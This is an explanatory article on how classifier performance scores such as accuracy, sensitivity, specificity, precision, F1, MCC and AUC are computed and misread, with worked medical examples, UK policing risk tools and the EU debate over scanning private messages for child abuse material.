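# How non-expert reviewers read accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision

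## Four counts and the scores computed from them

A classifier is a tool that assigns each case to one of two groups. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate messages, hospitals use them to pick out patients who may need urgent attention, and some police forces use them to estimate who is likely to commit a serious offence. Developers usually report a classifier's performance as a few percentages, most often accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. These are all calculated from the same four counts, but each is a different ratio of those counts, so one tool can score 95% on one measure and 15% on another.

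The people who must approve or oversee such tools often have no training in statistics or machine learning. These non-expert reviewers include lay members of ethics committees, legislators, officials and managers deciding whether to buy. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England. Its members include lay people, police representatives and academics from fields such as law, philosophy and computer science. They read briefing papers, question the force's data scientists, and may then advise approving a project, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it. They may also ask for more information, or recommend a change of course for something already in use. The committee only advises, and others decide whether to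 go ahead. To choose among these options, members need some idea of how often the tool errs and in which direction, and they get that information from the developers' scores.

### How a classifier reaches a yes or no

Many classifiers work in two steps, which *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains for non-technical readers. First, the tool computes a number from the facts it has about a case. Then it compares the number with a threshold, a cut-off that someone sets before the tool is used. A home pregnancy test is one of the simplest examples because it has only one input, the concentration of certain hormones in urine. A spam filter uses the words in a message.

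Cases above the threshold go into the positive group and the rest into the negative group. "Positive" means only that the tool has detected what it was built to detect, which may be a tumour or a future crime. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* (2026) points out that the choice of which group to call positive is arbitrary. Swapping the labels would also swap the values of sensitivity and specificity, so a reviewer has to know what counts as positive to interpret any of the scores.

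Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a tutorial for developers, describes a spam filter that gives one email a value of 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when one group is much larger than the other. West Midlands Police, for instance, chose 0.6 for a model that forecasts which offenders will go on to cause serious harm. The value a model gives often looks like a probability, and people treat it as one, but Scantamburlo and colleagues caution that it need not be one in the strict sense.

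### Sorting the cases into four cells

To find out how often a classifier is right, developers run it on cases whose outcome they already know, preferably cases not used to build it. Durham Constabulary and Cambridge University built their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which supports custody decisions, from 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. A later check used 14,882 events from 2013. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, such results carry over to future cases only if the test set is large enough, it was not used in training, and the future cases arise in the same way as the test cases. For example, a pregnancy test that worked well on teenagers might do worse on middle-aged women.

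Machine-learning researchers call the known outcome the ground truth. Medical researchers long spoke of a gold standard, meaning the best available test for a disease, such as a biopsy. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, reports that they increasingly prefer "reference standard" because some supposedly definitive tests have turned out to be open to doubt.

Suppose a hospital tries out a tool on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease it is meant to detect. The tool flags 90 of the ill patients and 495 of the healthy ones. The 90 ill patients it flagged are true positives (TP), and the 10 it missed are false negatives (FN). The 495 healthy patients it flagged are false positives (FP), or false alarms, and the other 9,405 are true negatives (TN). A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

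| | Actually ill | Actually healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (TP) | 495 (FP) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 (FN) | 9,405 (TN) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Here the columns show what is true of the patients and the rows show what the tool did, as in Google's layout. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, a function in the widely used programming library scikit-learn, puts the true groups in the rows and the tool's output in the columns. Anyone comparing two developers' tables needs to check the headings first, because if the layouts differ, they will mistake the false alarms in one table for the misses in the other.

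### Five fractions

Each score is a fraction of some group of patients, and the scores differ mostly in which group is the denominator.

| Score | The question it answers | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Of all patients, what share did the tool classify correctly? | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 9,495 / 10,000 = 94.95% |
| Sensitivity | Of the patients who are ill, what share did the tool flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
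| Specificity | Of the patients who are healthy, what share did the tool leave unflagged? | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% |
| Precision | Of the patients with a flag, what share are ill? | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |
| Negative predictive value | Of the patients without a flag, what share are healthy? | TN / (TN + FN) | 9,405 / 9,415 = 99.9% |

Accuracy is the easiest of these scores to explain, but it is also the most likely to mislead. A second tool that flags nobody would be wrong about the 100 ill patients and right about the 9,900 healthy ones. Its accuracy would be 99%, four points higher than that of the tool that finds 90 of the 100. Google shows its developers the same arithmetic and calls such a model useless. The second tool scores higher because accuracy gives a missed illness the same weight as a false alarm, and the tool makes fewer mistakes in total. It makes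 100, all of them missed illnesses, while the working tool makes 505, of which 495 are false alarms and 10 are misses.

Only some of the other scores reveal the idle tool's failure. Its sensitivity is zero, but its specificity is 100% because it never raises a false alarm. Its precision is undefined because there are no flagged patients to divide by. Its negative predictive value is 99%, which looks excellent but simply matches the share of patients who were healthy.

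A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, in which each counts in proportion to the size of its group. The base rate, the share of all cases that are actually positive, is 1% here, so:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate) = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9495

If the tool missed every ill patient, its sensitivity would fall to zero, but its accuracy would fall by only 0.9 percentage points. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls accuracy "a coarse and often misleading performance metric", which seems fair when outcomes are rare.

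Accuracy also needs a baseline when the outcome is common. A use case in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the best accuracy for predicting rearrest within one or two years is just under 70%, and describes this as unimpressive because the police rearrest so many people. When most cases are positive, the baseline is the accuracy of a rule that flags everybody. An accuracy figure means little until a reviewer knows what the better of two rules, flagging everybody or flagging nobody, would have scored on the same cases.

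### Columns and rows

Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the hospital's table. Sensitivity uses only the ill patients, so it wouldn't change if the 495 false alarms doubled. Specificity uses only the healthy patients. Precision and negative predictive value each use one row. Precision uses the 585 patients with a flag, ill or healthy, and negative predictive value uses the 9,415 without one. Accuracy uses all four counts in the table.

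Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator. The same 90 patients are 90% of those who are ill and 15.4% of those flagged. "The tool catches 90% of cases" and "a flag is right 15% of the time" sound nearly alike, but the first starts from people known to be ill and the second from people the tool has flagged. Trevethan explains that researchers use sensitivity and specificity to assess a test against a standard they trust, while a doctor uses the predictive values to assess a person on the basis of the test. A patient who has just received a positive result is in the doctor's situation, and so is a police officer looking at a flagged name.

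When a developer reports only one or two of these scores, a reviewer cannot work out the others without more information. The missing information is often the base rate, which strongly affects precision. Trevethan collected results from published medical studies to show how little pattern there is among the scores. A test for shoulder pain had a sensitivity of 96% and a precision of 15%. One for carpal tunnel syndrome had a sensitivity of only 5%, a specificity of 98% and a precision of 10%. A test for peripheral artery disease had a sensitivity of 45% and a precision of 100%.

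### Other names for the same scores

Inconsistent terminology makes these scores needlessly hard to understand. According to *The accuracy of yes/no classification*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania, people who work on pattern recognition generally use the terms precision and recall, while biomedical researchers use sensitivity and specificity. Recall and sensitivity are the same measure. Many reports also give the error rate instead of the success rate, in which case a lower number is better.

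| Score | Other names | The same result as an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Recall, true positive rate, probability of detection | False negative rate: 10% |
| Specificity | True negative rate | False positive rate, or probability of false alarm: 5% |
| Precision | Positive predictive value (PPV) | False discovery rate: 84.6% |
| Negative predictive value | NPV | False omission rate: 0.1% |

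In medicine, the base rate is called prevalence. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who get a flag, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. It is easily confused with the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, nearly 85% in the example. The Pennsylvania notes say that even experienced researchers get confused by the terms, and recommend going back to the two-by-two table. They also warn that the table should hold actual counts, because a table with only percentages may hide the base rate. F1 and AUC, two other measures that developers often report, are also based on these counts.

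### What happens when the threshold moves

Every score above applies to a single threshold. If the hospital raises the threshold, the tool flags fewer people. Some of the people no longer flagged are healthy, so false alarms fall and specificity rises. Others are ill, so misses increase and sensitivity falls. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. The table below adds two other thresholds to the invented example.

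| Threshold | Ill patients flagged (of 100) | Healthy patients flagged (of 9,900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97 | 1,485 | 97% | 85% | 6.1% | 85.1% |
| Original | 90 | 495 | 90% | 95% | 15.4% | 94.95% |
| Higher | 70 | 198 | 70% | 98% | 26.1% | 97.7% |

Moving from the original threshold to the lower one finds seven more ill patients but produces 990 more false alarms. Moving from the original to the higher one produces 297 fewer false alarms but misses 20 more ill patients. Accuracy is highest at the higher threshold, and would keep rising if the hospital raised the threshold until the tool flagged nobody.

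Sensitivity and specificity do not trade off one for one. A small change in the cutoff may miss no additional ill patients, so specificity improves while sensitivity stays the same. A better tool, whose numbers separate the ill from the healthy more cleanly, can also beat an older one on both scores. But for a given tool, when the numbers for ill and healthy patients overlap, a large gain in one score nearly always lowers the other.

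Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate the trade-off with data from a study by Aminsharifi and colleagues. All 2,162 men in the study had a raised blood level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and then had a biopsy, which found clinically significant cancer in 499 of them. The question was whether PSA density, the blood level divided by the volume of the prostate, could have identified some of the men who did not need a biopsy.

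With a cut-off of 0.08, the measure caught 98% of the cancers, but its specificity was only 16%. It would have missed 10 cancers and correctly spared 263 men a biopsy, but 1,400 men without significant cancer would still have had one. A cut-off of 0.15 would have raised specificity to 57%, sparing roughly 950 men, and lowered sensitivity to 72%, missing about 140 cancers. At 0.05, sensitivity was 99.6% and specificity was 3%, with about two cancers missed and some 50 men spared. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing a cut-off, since it was 35% at 0.08, while never doing a biopsy would have scored 77% on the same men and missed all 499 cancers.

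Aminsharifi and colleagues chose 0.08 because they had decided in advance to aim for a negative predictive value of 95%, so that a man who skipped the biopsy could be fairly confident that he had chosen correctly. This required a judgement about which mistake is worse, and the makers of HART built the same kind of judgement into their model's training. They call it a "dangerous error" when the tool places a serious offender in a lower risk group, and a "cautious error" when it places a less serious offender too high. Senior members of the constabulary helped set the relative weights of the two errors, and the finished model makes roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one.

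### When the record is a proxy

All of these calculations assume that the columns of the table correctly separate people who are actually positive from those who are not. Outside the laboratory, whoever fills in the table usually determines this by consulting a record.

Some ill patients have no diagnosis in their medical records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites underdiagnosis among patients who receive poor care or have trouble getting any. Suppose that 20 of the hospital's 495 false alarms were patients who were ill but had never been diagnosed. The tool was right about them, and its true precision is 110 out of 585, or 18.8%. If the 20 undiagnosed patients were instead among those the tool did not flag, its true sensitivity is 90 out of 120, or 75%, rather than the reported 90%. The hospital's table is the same in both cases, so even a careful reader could not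 detect the problem from it.

In criminal justice the gap is wider, because nobody observes offending directly. West Midlands Police (2019) told its ethics committee that its model counts an offence only if the force had enough evidence to charge the person. A man who commits a robbery but escapes a charge is therefore treated as not having committed it, so he may be recorded as a false positive if the model flagged him and as a true negative if it did not. The force's officers found this frustrating, according to its *Clarification about the potential use of suspect data* (2023), and its data scientists asked the committee to consider counting suspects not yet charged. That would capture more of the real offending but also count more innocent people as offenders.

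Sometimes the truth is known for only some cases. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) uses 61 solved cases to test methods of linking romance frauds. In each, a court had convicted someone or the police were highly certain who was responsible. Solved frauds probably differ from unsolved ones, so the scores probably describe how well the methods work on cases that are easier to link.

A proxy does most harm when it is biased in one direction. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a simple model by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, in which arrests depend partly on what a person does and partly on where the person lives. Developers can see the arrests and the neighbourhood but not the behaviour. If they add the neighbourhood to their tool, it may predict arrests better and behaviour worse. They would then see its scores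 rise, because they can check it only against arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that such a tool would be correct to predict that someone in a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, but that it would be wrong to infer that this person is more likely to commit another crime.

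## Why precision falls when the target is rare

The hospital's tool found 90% of the ill patients and left 95% of the healthy ones unflagged, yet only 15% of the patients it flagged were ill. The hospital had 99 healthy patients for every ill one, so the 5% of healthy patients that the tool flagged far outnumbered the 90% of ill patients that it found. Precision falls for the same reason in any classifier that looks for something rare.

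### Precision from three numbers

The true positives are the ill patients multiplied by the sensitivity, and the false positives are the healthy patients multiplied by one minus the specificity. Putting these into the fraction for precision, and dividing top and bottom by the total number of patients, gives a formula that needs no counts:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

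For the hospital, the numerator is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator is that figure plus the false alarms, 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, which makes 0.0585. Precision is therefore 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15.4%. The next table shows the results for 100,000 patients at different base rates, with sensitivity held at 90% and specificity at 95%.

| Base rate | Ill patients | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Precision |
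|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 / 22,000 = 81.8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 900 / 5,850 = 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 90 / 5,085 = 1.8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the last two rows, because nearly everyone is healthy in both. The number of true positives falls to a tenth of what it was, so precision falls. Negative predictive value rises from 97.4% in the top row to 99.99% in the bottom row, so a patient who isn't flagged can be more confident of being healthy when the disease is rare.

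A flag with a precision of 1.8% is still informative. The tool's positive likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, is 90% / 5% = 18. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of illness by 18, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999, so illness is much more likely than before but still unlikely.

### The last decimal of specificity

Specificities of 99.9% and 99% look almost the same, but a tool with the first flags one healthy person in 1,000, and a tool with the second flags ten. If the base rate is 0.1% and both tools have a sensitivity of 90%, false alarms among 100,000 people rise from 100 with the first tool to 999 with the second, and precision drops from 47% to 8%.

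Better sensitivity would raise precision only slightly. If the tool with 99% specificity found all 100 ill people instead of 90, its precision would go from 8.3% to 9.1%. Rounding the specificity also matters, because "99%" could stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which means between 500 and 1,500 false alarms per 100,000 healthy people.

### From the test set to real use

With a base rate of 0.1%, a developer would need 100,000 cases to get 100 positives, so many developers build test sets with a much larger share of positives than they expect in use. This is sensible for estimating sensitivity, but it inflates precision. The hospital's tool would have a precision of 94.7% if half the test cases were ill, but only 1.8% in a population where one person in 1,000 is ill.

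*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2021), which drew on experts from more than 60 institutions, lists "missing prevalence correction" among the pitfalls in evaluating image classifiers. To make the correction, a reviewer puts the base rate expected in use into the formula above. The reviewer can use the share of positives in the test set only if the sample is representative of the population, as *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* specifies.

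The expected base rate can be wrong if people have changed how they record cases. Belgium counted 11,910 reports of online child sexual abuse in 2023 and 4,284 in 2024, a 64% fall. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Belgium had started counting only reports its police could act on. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes on most such reports to European police, recorded a 36% fall in its reports about Belgium.

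### Sensitivity and specificity move too

The table above treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the tool, as textbooks often do. Monaghan and colleagues call them "inherently stable", but add that a study's design and population can indirectly make them vary with prevalence. The assumption holds if the proportion of ill people changes but the kinds of people within the ill and healthy groups stay the same, though often these change too.

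*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a population in which disease becomes rarer because the average of an underlying measurement shifts while the threshold stays the same. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each varying by as much as 30%, and likelihood ratios vary tenfold. One explanation is that more of the remaining ill people are borderline cases, which are easy to miss, while more of the healthy people are far from the threshold. A test developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease will therefore typically miss a larger share of cases, and raise false alarms for a smaller share of healthy people, when family doctors use it for screening. The reverse happens when doctors use a screening test mainly on patients who already have symptoms.

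Suppose that at a base rate of 0.1% the hospital tool's sensitivity fell to 80% and its specificity rose to 98%. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 80 who are ill and 1,998 who are healthy, for a precision of 3.8%. Calculating precision as if sensitivity and specificity had stayed fixed would have given a figure wrong by a factor of two, but the great majority of flags would be false in either case.

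### Scanning private messages in the EU

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse. Opponents call theregulation Chat Control. It would have allowed orders requiring messaging services to search their users' content. The reviewers were the lawmakers of the European Parliament and the governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council.

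The proposal covered known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult solicits a child. To find known images, a service computes a numerical fingerprint, or hash, of each image and checks it against a database of images that analysts have confirmed as abusive. To find new images and grooming, the service needs a classifier that estimates how likely the content is to be abusive.

In an infographic, the European Commission (2023) told the public that the "accuracy rate of existing technologies can reach 99.9%". The number probably comes from the Commission's impact assessment, where it was a precision figure. According to CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, the assessment reported that a classifier made by Thorn, a US organisation, could be set to a precision of 99.9%, and that at that setting it found 80% of the abuse material in the data.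 The figures came from bench tests, apparently Thorn's own, which nobody had independently verified.

The precision measured in a bench test depends on how much abuse material the testers include. CRIN describes a scenario from an assessment by the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023). In it, a platform carries one billion messages a day, 10,000 of them contain abuse material, and the tool finds 8,000 of those. The assessment assumes that the tool wrongly flags 0.1% of all messages. The table compares that assumption with two readings of Thorn's figure.

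| Assumption | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Precision is 99.9% on the platform itself | 8 | 99.9% |
| Precision was 99.9% on a test set that was half abuse material | about 800,000 | 1.0% |
| The tool wrongly flags 0.1% of all messages | 1 million | 0.8% |

The Parliament's assessment estimated that checking a million false alarms a day, at ten seconds each, would take 400 people, or about 800 allowing for training, holidays and weekends. It judged this unfeasible. However, the assessment assumed the 0.1% figure, which does not follow from a precision of 99.9%. The middle row is also hypothetical, but it shows that Thorn's figure could have been correct in the laboratory and the tool could still have raised a very large number of false alarms in use.

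Others mixed up the denominators. *EU backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws* (2024), a press investigation, first took the 0.1% figure to mean that one in 1,000 scanned images would be a false positive, then applied it only to flagged images. If a service scans a million images and flags 1,000, the first reading gives 1,000 false alarms and the second gives one. The Commission made a similar mistake in its 2025 report, which equates a precision of 99% with "a 0.1% false positive rate". A precision of 99% means that 1% of flags are wrong, and calculating the false positive rate from it also requires the base rate and sensitivity.

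The impact assessment cited an accuracy of 88% for a Microsoft tool that detects grooming. According to CRIN, Microsoft advised against relying on that figure in EU policy discussions because it came from a single English-language technique and a small data set. The Commission's later report gives an "accuracy rate" of 87% for the social app Yubo. This is precision, because moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged conversations. The report then cites research with an accuracy of 92% in the usual sense, so a lawmaker who compares the two figures would be comparing different measures.

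### What happened in use

Five companies sent the Commission data for 2023 and 2024, which gives a better picture than the bench tests do. Google's reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 images and other items that hash matching flagged in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024, so its precision on real traffic was about 99%. Yubo's figures cover new images and grooming, and its moderators took no action on 20% of flagged cases in the first year and 13% in the second. Meta reported an error rate of 0.32% for 2023, but it counted as errors only the items it restored after a user appealed. Microsoft did not have enough data to calculate a rate.

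Microsoft supplied something close to a base rate. In 2023, it identified about 32,000 of 11.7 billion items as abuse material, or 0.00027%. The true share may be higher, since nobody knows what the tools missed. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those items would have produced nearly 12 million false alarms. Google's results suggest that hash matching has a far lower false positive rate. A widely quoted estimate for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing tool, is no more than one false positive in 50 billion, but it comes from the tool's developer, and CRIN notes that there has been no independent review. The companies gave no separate figure for classifiers of new images, and the Parliament's assessment found that tools for detecting new material and grooming had "substantially lower accuracy".

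In *Leak on chat control*, Breyer, writing as a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, reported leaked answers in which the Commission expected one in ten conversations flagged for grooming to be innocent. Breyer applied that rate to 29 million reports a year and estimated about 3 million wrongful disclosures. The estimate is weak because only 1.5 million NCMEC reports were about the EU in 2022, and fewer than 8,000 of those concerned grooming.

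Breyer also cited Ylva Johansson, then the commissioner responsible, who admitted that police find at most 25% of reports criminally relevant. He concluded that the other 75% were false positives. But police may set a report aside even when the tool made no mistake. Swedish police told the Commission that several reports can concern one user and that some describe acts that are not crimes in Sweden. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, gives examples of images that perhaps no one should have reported, such as naked children on a beach or pictures that teenagers willingly sent each other.

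Even when a flagged image is abuse material, the account's owner may not have posted it. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports that in 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations because someone had hijacked the suspects' accounts to post such material.

### How supporters replied

The Commission's 2025 report answers the objection about errors mainly by pointing to human reviewers, who it says "overwhelmingly" confirm what the tools flag. It adds that companies can choose a threshold that produces fewer false alarms but more misses. It concedes that the data cannot settle whether scanning is proportionate, but finds no indications that it is disproportionate. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-protection groups, lists the prediction of many false positives among its "myths". It argues that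 detecting new material and grooming saves lives, which affects how many false alarms are worth accepting but not how many there will be.

Lawmakers had trouble checking the original figures. heise's *Chat control & Kutcher* reports that the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for withholding documents about Thorn on grounds of commercial interest, although Thorn had already published some of the information. In her 2023 letter to the Parliament, reproduced in Reuter and Meister's *EU-Innenkommissarin Johansson weist Lobby-Vorwürfe zurück*, Johansson defended the consultations with Thorn and others but gave no accuracy figures.

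Wilde argues that better figures would help only with known images, because new material has no correct labels to test a tool against, so the tool's error rate cannot be established in advance. This claim is too strong for precision, since moderators can check a sample of flags, as Yubo's do. It is much more persuasive for sensitivity, because at Microsoft's rate of detection, reviewers estimating the misses would have to read roughly 370,000 randomly chosen private items for each abusive one they found.

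### The law in December 2026

The negotiations have largely been about whom to scan, which also determines the base rate. Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that in June 2026 the Council wanted to let services choose to scan all users, while the Parliament wanted to make scanning mandatory but limit it to suspects. Wilde reports that research classifiers at North Rhine-Westphalia's cybercrime unit wrongly flag 5% to 7% of innocent images in material already seized from suspects. If a fifth of that material were abusive and the tool caught 90% of it, at least three-quarters of its flags would be right, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 on the Parliament's imagined platform.

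An interim regulation adopted in July allows voluntary scanning of content that is not end-to-end encrypted until 3 April 2028 (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, 2026). For the permanent law, negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, which only the sender and recipient can read. By late November, they had not settled whether voluntary scanning may cover new material and grooming, or whether it must be limited to specific targets with a judge's approval. Shortly before government representatives were due to consider a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The next round of talks with the Parliament is scheduled for 8 December.

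## Why developers report different scores

The figures that EU lawmakers saw for scanning tools mixed precision with accuracy. Developers can choose from dozens of scores, and reviewers usually see only the few that developers pick. Some reasons for the choice are technical. For example, a developer may not know which threshold a hospital will use. Other developers pick scores because they are customary in their research field or because they make a tool look good.

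### What researchers report

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to list the scores each paper reported for classifiers with two outcomes. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, which covers machine learning for health, only 33.6% of papers reported accuracy, while 78.8% reported AUC, a measure of how well a tool ranks cases.

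The researchers found the same pattern with a stronger model. They also checked a few papers by hand and found the lists reliable for accuracy and AUC, but less so for precision and recall. The survey covers only research papers, so it may not describe what vendors tell buyers. Still, accuracy was strikingly common for a conference about fairness, since it doesn't show which kind of mistake a tool makes.

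### Scores that combine other scores

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the hospital's tool, it is (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%. The idle tool that flags nobody gets only 50%, so its flaw is visible in balanced accuracy but not in plain accuracy. However, a tool with high balanced accuracy can still have low precision. If the share of patients who were ill fell from one in five to one in 1,000, balanced accuracy would stay at 92.5% while precision fell from 82% to 2%.

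Balanced accuracy also implies a judgement that few reviewers would notice. In the example, it counts one missed illness as heavily as 99 false alarms, because one percentage point of sensitivity is one ill patient and one percentage point of specificity is 99 healthy ones. If the base rate were 0.1%, a miss would count as much as 999 false alarms, even if nobody considered the disease more serious.

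F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. It can be calculated directly from the counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 180 / (180 + 495 + 10) = 26.3%

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. If the hospital's test had included only 500 healthy patients and the tool had flagged 495 of them, F1 would still be 26.3%. F1 also depends on which group the developer calls positive. With healthy patients as the positive group, the same 10,000 results give an F1 of 97.4%. A reviewer who sees only F1 also cannot tell whether precision or sensitivity is the lower of the two.

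The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the tool's classifications correlate with the truth. It is 1 if every classification is correct, 0 if the tool does no better than chance, and −1 if every classification is wrong. The formula uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The hospital's tool has an MCC of 0.36. MCC can be close to 1 only if sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high, which makes it hard to inflate. But 0.36 has no everyday meaning, and it does not show whether the tool misses patients or raises false alarms.

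These scores can also disagree about which threshold is best. The next table applies them to the three thresholds from the hospital example.

| Threshold | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 1,485 | 85.1% | 91.0% | 11.5% | 0.22 |
| Original | 10 | 495 | 94.95% | 92.5% | 26.3% | 0.36 |
| Higher | 30 | 198 | 97.7% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 0.42 |

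A developer who used balanced accuracy to choose the threshold would keep the original one, while a developer who used accuracy, F1 or MCC would move to the higher one and miss 20 more patients who are ill.

AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on any single threshold. The curve, known as the ROC curve, plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC is also the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random ranking has 0.5. Joining the three thresholds in the table with straight lines gives the hospital's tool an AUC of about 0.96. Journalists sometimes misreport AUC as the share of patients a tool classifies correctly. AUC also does not show what share of flags are wrong, which is 85% at the original threshold.

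### What training optimises

Developers rarely train a tool on the score they report. During training, a program adjusts the model in many small steps, each meant to bring its numbers closer to the known outcomes. Accuracy is a poor guide for this because a small step often moves no case across the threshold, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Developers therefore train with measures that respond to small changes.

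One such measure is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. Researchers call it the Brier score when they use it to evaluate a finished model. Another is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Flores and colleagues point out that developers often train with log loss and then select the final model using a score with a fixed threshold. Fewer than 15% of the papers in their survey reported measures of this kind.

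The Brier score and log loss both reflect calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match what actually happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of being ill, about 20 of them turn out to be ill. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between AUC and calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but 434 of the women had malignant tumours, 23% more than its probabilities implied. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but make even a woman at very high risk appear safe. Calibration matters most when doctors or officers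 see the number and treat it as a probability.

### Unequal costs and unknown thresholds

Surgeons can use ADNEX to decide between advanced surgery, which suits a malignant tumour, and a more conservative operation. A common recommendation is advanced surgery if the probability of malignancy is at least 10%. Of every ten women with a probability of exactly 10%, on average one would need advanced surgery and nine would have it unnecessarily. The threshold therefore implies that missing one malignant tumour is as bad as nine unnecessary advanced operations. A threshold of 50% would imply that the two errors are equally bad.

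Accuracy counts all errors equally. In criminal sentencing, Flores and colleagues note, this means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. A developer who thinks false alarms are worse than misses may prefer specificity, as the data scientists at West Midlands Police did, and one who is more worried about misses may prefer sensitivity.

If a score's weighting of errors doesn't match their relative harm, the score can get worse when the model improves. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low, more women had a predicted risk above the 10% threshold, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Calibration improved, but accuracy, F1 and MCC all got worse. The 10% threshold implies that a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, and none of these scores uses that weighting.

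*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), published in a medical journal, argues that a performance measure should meet two criteria. It should be "proper", meaning that on average no incorrect set of probabilities can score better than the correct one, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the costs of errors explicitly. Of the 32 measures examined, 17 met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

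Developers often do not know how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, because users have not agreed on it. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 false alarms per true positive, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. Developers can publish an AUC without deciding how to weigh the two errors. AUC also suits tools that rank people for a limited but varying number of places, such as intensive-care beds.

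AUC avoids the choice of a threshold, but it still assigns costs to errors. Flores and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the statistician David Hand, show that AUC can be rewritten as an average cost of errors. The weights in that average come from the model's outputs, so the cost assigned to missing a cancer in effect depends on the model. They prefer to ask experts for a plausible range of thresholds and average the costs over only that range.

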